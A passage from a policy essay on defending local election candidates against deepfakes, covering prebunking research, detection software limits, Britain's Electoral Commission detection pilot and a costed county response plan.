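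The closest evidence that learning facts in advance protects people concerns rumours of election fraud. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, gave some Americans an explanation of how officials keep elections secure and gave others unrelated material. Of those who read the explanation, 10.6% believed false statements about fraud, compared with 19.5% of those who read the unrelated material.

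Those facts contradicted the rumours directly. A paragraph about a candidate's job and family can't contradict a fake video of her taking a bribe. But if she used her space to explain that she has spent years keeping a school open, that could contradict a fake promise to close it. Candidates would therefore get more protection from stating their positions on the main local disputes than from listing their qualifications.

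### Warnings before a fake appears

Officials can predict some false claims because the same rumours about voting return at every election. *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, October 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, listed the rumours voters were likely to see. During the 2025 elections, Utah's lieutenant governor, Deirdre Henderson, warned voters on X about an AI-generated image of false results that had appeared before the polls closed, according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

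It is much harder to predict which council candidate a forger will choose and what the fake will show, but a fake withdrawal is one of the few predictable kinds. Just before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, pulling out of the race. Before every election, a county could tell voters that it will announce any withdrawal on its own website. This message would not need to mention AI or any candidate.

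AI can make these messages cheaper to write. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft articles against five myths about the 2024 election, using verified facts and an expert-written template. They tested the articles on 4,293 registered voters, who also read a persuasive article in favour of one of the myths. The AI-written articles limited the damage to people's confidence in the election, and the benefit was still measurable a week later, according to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*. Human feedback on the drafts didn't make them more effective. The researchers have released a demo that election officials can try.

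The method depends on having verified facts ready. A clerk has them for a rumour about voting machines, but not for a secret recording of a school board candidate at a private party.

Another approach is to teach voters to judge for themselves whether what they see is real. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons, including written tips, example pictures and a game, on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to recognise fake images by up to 13 percentage points without making them more suspicious of real ones, whereas some earlier lessons had improved recognition but also increased suspicion of real images.

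In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people the persuasion tactics that recur in false claims, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. They also reminded people that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. In an experiment with 749 American adults, they measured on a seven-point scale how much more believable people found true claims than false ones.

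The lesson widened this gap by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics but by only 0.04 points for familiar ones, and the average gain across all claims was not statistically significant. People's belief in true claims stayed the same. The result for unfamiliar topics is promising because voters know little about most local candidates, but the experiment used written claims about news events, not videos of politicians. Participants also practised on three examples, which few voters would do for a school board election.

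These lessons worked better than the general warning that Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested, which made people more suspicious of a genuine video as well as a fake. This may be because the lessons gave people something specific to look for. Carey and colleagues also found that warning people about attempts to mislead them didn't make facts about election security more effective. Republicans who got only the facts were less likely to believe false claims (19.7%) than those who also got the warning (24.4%) or those who got neither (41.3%). Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, said that people who receive a warning "can become more skeptical of the message itself", according to the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections*.

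A county should therefore lead with the facts and leave out the alarm, but it also has to get people to read its message. Experts who weren't involved in the research by Carey and colleagues doubted how well such messages would work in the real world, according to Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*. Participants in an experiment agree to read the message, whereas a clerk's post about ballot security has to compete with other posts on Facebook.

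American counties also get less federal help than they used to. Carey and colleagues took the material for their American experiments from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that advised local officials on election security. Scientific American reports that the government has since deleted the agency's "Rumor vs. Reality" page. In 2025 the government also stopped funding a national centre that election offices used to share warnings about threats. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, states and technology companies was weakening shortly before the 2026 midterms, according to people involved. A large state can do some of this work itself, but a clerk with two employees probably can't.

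### What candidates can prepare

In the NOTUS article, Matt Hodges, a strategist who helps Democratic campaigns find technical staff, advised candidates to post often in their own voice so that voters "develop an ear for what's real". This probably helps famous politicians more than local ones. In the voice-cloning experiment by Wenger and colleagues, hearing up to two minutes of a stranger's real voice didn't help listeners recognise a clone. Few voters will listen to a candidate for county commission for longer than that.

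An established account is still useful because supporters and reporters know where to look for a denial. Hodges also recommended having contacts at the social media companies and an emergency channel for reaching voters. A local candidate can set up the channel by collecting phone numbers, but is unlikely to have a contact at Meta. The county election office could find a contact there and pass on reports from every candidate.

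The office and local reporters also need to know that a denial really comes from the candidate. Governing describes a training exercise in which a local election official received an AI-generated video of her state's elections director. She knew him well enough to notice that his speech and gestures were off, but realised she might not have spotted a fake email from a state lawyer. Checking the address or calling the sender back would address that risk. The exercise led to a seven-step checklist, which its organisers sent to every election official in the country. Candidates can make such a call possible by giving the clerk and the nearest newsroom a phone number when they register.

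Recordings of public events can settle some disputes within minutes. They also give forgers more material, but one speech is usually enough to clone a voice, so a candidate adds little risk by recording other events.

The most convincing denial of a fake might come from the opponent of the candidate it targets. Carey and colleagues showed some people statements by Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud. Among Republicans, 43.8% of those who saw the statements accepted that Joe Biden had won in 2020, compared with 32.5% of those who saw unrelated material. The effect was no longer detectable about a month later, but a correction made the weekend before an election only has to work until election day.

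Rival candidates could agree in advance to publicly reject fakes of each other. The agreement wouldn't help if the opponent had made the fake, and an opponent who wasn't sure a clip was fake could reasonably refuse to comment. But it would be free, and voters would want to know if a candidate refused to sign it.

All of this preparation takes perhaps a day of a candidate's time. Nobody seems to have tested whether prepared candidates lose fewer votes to a fake, but preparing saves hours, which matter a lot in the last few days before the vote.

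### Detection software and shared desks

Before the 2024 election, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported experts' advice that voters use free detectors such as TrueMedia.org. The nonprofit service closed in January 2025 and made its software public. A university could run it, but a weekly paper with two reporters probably couldn't. A detector also needs regular updates to recognise fakes from new tools.

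Detectors also do worse on clips from social media than on older test collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection drawn partly from material people sent to TrueMedia, showed large drops in accuracy for freely available detectors of images, audio and video. Commercial products did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

The detector that Livernoche and colleagues used in Canada caught 77.9% of fake images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. Suppose a newsroom uses it only on suspicious pictures, half of which are fake. A picture it flags would then have a 99% chance of being fake, and a picture it doesn't flag would still have an 18% chance. An editor could therefore use this detector to help confirm that a suspicious picture is fake, but not to establish that it is real.

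Ordinary chatbots are a poor way to check for fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that British ministers rejected such a ban in a parliamentary debate at the end of November 2026 because there was no "reliable" way to tell what AI had made.

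With a shared desk, small newsrooms could call a specialist instead of interpreting a program's results themselves. If two specialists cost $160,000 a year in total and 50 counties split the bill equally, each county would pay $3,200. The specialists could examine the file while a local reporter looked for people who had been at the event. This division of work might have prevented the Oregon Journalism Project's mistake about the upside-down flag.

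The desk couldn't watch every race. Full Fact, Britain's largest fact-checking charity, spent more than 450 hours monitoring the 2024 general election campaign and reached about 217 verdicts. It published six fact-checks about a single parliamentary by-election in 2026, which shows that specialists can cover a small area when the whole country is interested in it. But more than 25,000 candidates stood in Britain's elections in May 2026, according to the Electoral Commission's *Post poll statement* (2026). A desk serving that many candidates would have to wait for people to send it suspicious clips.

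It should also accept material unrelated to AI. Full Fact's biggest investigation of those elections concerned misleading bar charts in local leaflets, according to its *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026).

### Money for local reporting

A reporter who already knows the candidates can check claims that no detector can. Researchers who study local news wrote in PoliticsHome that they found a higher rate of misinformation in Gorton and Denton, in Greater Manchester, before its by-election than in places without an election. It included invented quotes attributed to the Reform UK candidate, Matthew Goodwin, and a claim, illustrated with AI-generated images, that the Green candidate, Hannah Spencer, lived in a "massive house". Software might have flagged the images, but somebody had to ask Goodwin about the quotes and find out where Spencer lived.

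One reporter might cost $70,000 a year in salary and benefits, nearly seven times as much as the voter guide. The evidence that the money would protect candidates is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from research on what places lose when newspapers close, and a new website doesn't start with an old newspaper's readers or contacts. No published study seems to have measured whether opening a nonprofit newsroom changes how many voters believe a fake. Nonprofit newsrooms can also make mistakes, as the Oregon Journalism Project did.

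Local reporting is worth paying for anyway, because reporters also cover budgets, schools and courts all year. But it is the slowest and most expensive measure a county could choose to protect a single election, and a reporter hired in September won't have much of an audience by November.

### Britain's detection pilot

The UK's Electoral Commission tried a system for finding deepfakes between April and June 2026, around the May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. The software looked for fake audio and video intended to mislead people about voting or to depict candidates falsely, and human analysts reviewed what it found. The commission could alert candidates, refer material to the police and ask platforms to remove it, but had no power to remove it itself.

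The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147 items. Analysts judged ten of them seriously misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police, according to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. Vijay Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, said those posts hadn't had a "giant effect".

Ten is surprisingly few for more than 25,000 candidates. Serious fakes might be rare, or the system might have missed most of them. In a survey, 30% of voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician before the elections (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*). But the survey counted all AI-generated content, including harmless jokes, and people named the leaders of Labour and Reform UK as the British politicians most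 often faked (Cooke, 2026). Neither figure shows how many fakes of council candidates there were.

The commission now aims to tell candidates about a significant deepfake within three hours of it appearing, because Rangarajan thinks that is about how long a post takes to go viral. It doesn't wait to find out who made the fake, which can take weeks or months. A quick alert could save most of a day for a candidate who is out knocking on doors. The candidate would still have to reach voters, and a scan of public posts would miss a clip in a private neighbourhood group.

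With an alert, officials also don't have to decide publicly who is telling the truth. R Street Institute argues that governments should correct false claims about voting and generally leave claims about candidates to the campaigns. Having officials judge claims about candidates is a serious concern in American counties, where the chief election official is often elected with a party label and may be on the same ballot as the person in the clip. If a Republican clerk declared a damaging video of a Republican commissioner fake, many Democrats would doubt it, and their doubt would be reasonable if the clerk's only evidence was a detector's score.

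Rangarajan said it was "not obvious" that his commission was the right place for large-scale monitoring, and a single American county is certainly not the right place. A state election office or a group of universities could run such a system for many counties, as long as someone in each county was on duty to receive the alerts.

### A plan for one county

Suppose the small county has $15,000 to spend before a November election for county commission and school board. A way to respond on the last weekend is a better first purchase than the voter guide, even though the guide reaches the most people. A fake of a little-known candidate does the most damage that weekend, when the election office is normally closed.

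| Order | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two employees on call over the last weekend, 16 hours each at $40 an hour | $1,300 |
| 2 | Two text alerts to 5,000 subscribers at 4 cents each | $400 |
| 3 | A camera and microphone for public meetings and a candidate forum | $1,500 |
| 4 | A voter guide for all 20,000 addresses | $10,200 |
| 5 | 32 hours of freelance reporting at $50 an hour | $1,600 |

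The county starts preparing in the summer, when it registers to send bulk texts. When candidates file their papers, the clerk collects a phone number from each and hands out a one-page list of whom to call. The county invites residents to sign up for alerts on the same forms and web pages they use to register to vote or check their polling place.

The clerk also publishes the rules for the alerts. If a clip of a candidate appears in the last week before the election, that candidate may submit one reply of up to 50 words about the clip, without mentioning an opponent. The clerk sends it to subscribers unedited, under the candidate's name, with a link to the county's recording if the clip is presented as showing a public event. Every candidate has the same right to reply, and the clerk never rules on whether the clip is fake. The county's lawyer should check the rules beforehand.

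Under this arrangement, a candidate caught in a genuine recording could use the reply to lie, which is why the link matters. An alert could also publicise the clip, so the candidate should decide whether to send one.

In the earlier example of a town election, a fake switched 90 votes and moved the margin by 1.8 points. If a quarter of the voters subscribed to the alerts, and half of those read the reply and disregarded the fake, the alerts would prevent about 11 of the 90 switches. If half of all voters read the guide and were a third less likely to switch as a result, the guide alone would prevent 15.

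The first three purchases cost $3,200, or about $290 for each switch they prevent, compared with $680 for the guide. With both, the fake moves the margin by about 1.3 points, so a candidate with a 1.5-point lead would win instead of losing. These assumptions are guesses, and the alerts wouldn't help if nobody subscribed or nobody told the candidate about the clip. The guide would still help in either case, which is the main reason to spend most of the money on it. A county with only $5,000 could put the guide online instead of mailing it.

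The county should give the last $1,600 to a library foundation or a similar independent group, which would choose the reporter, because officials shouldn't pay someone to judge the candidates. The list doesn't include a detector subscription. For a clip of Thursday's board meeting, the county's own recording would be better evidence than a detector's score, and for a clip of a private party, a reporter who can find another guest would be more useful.
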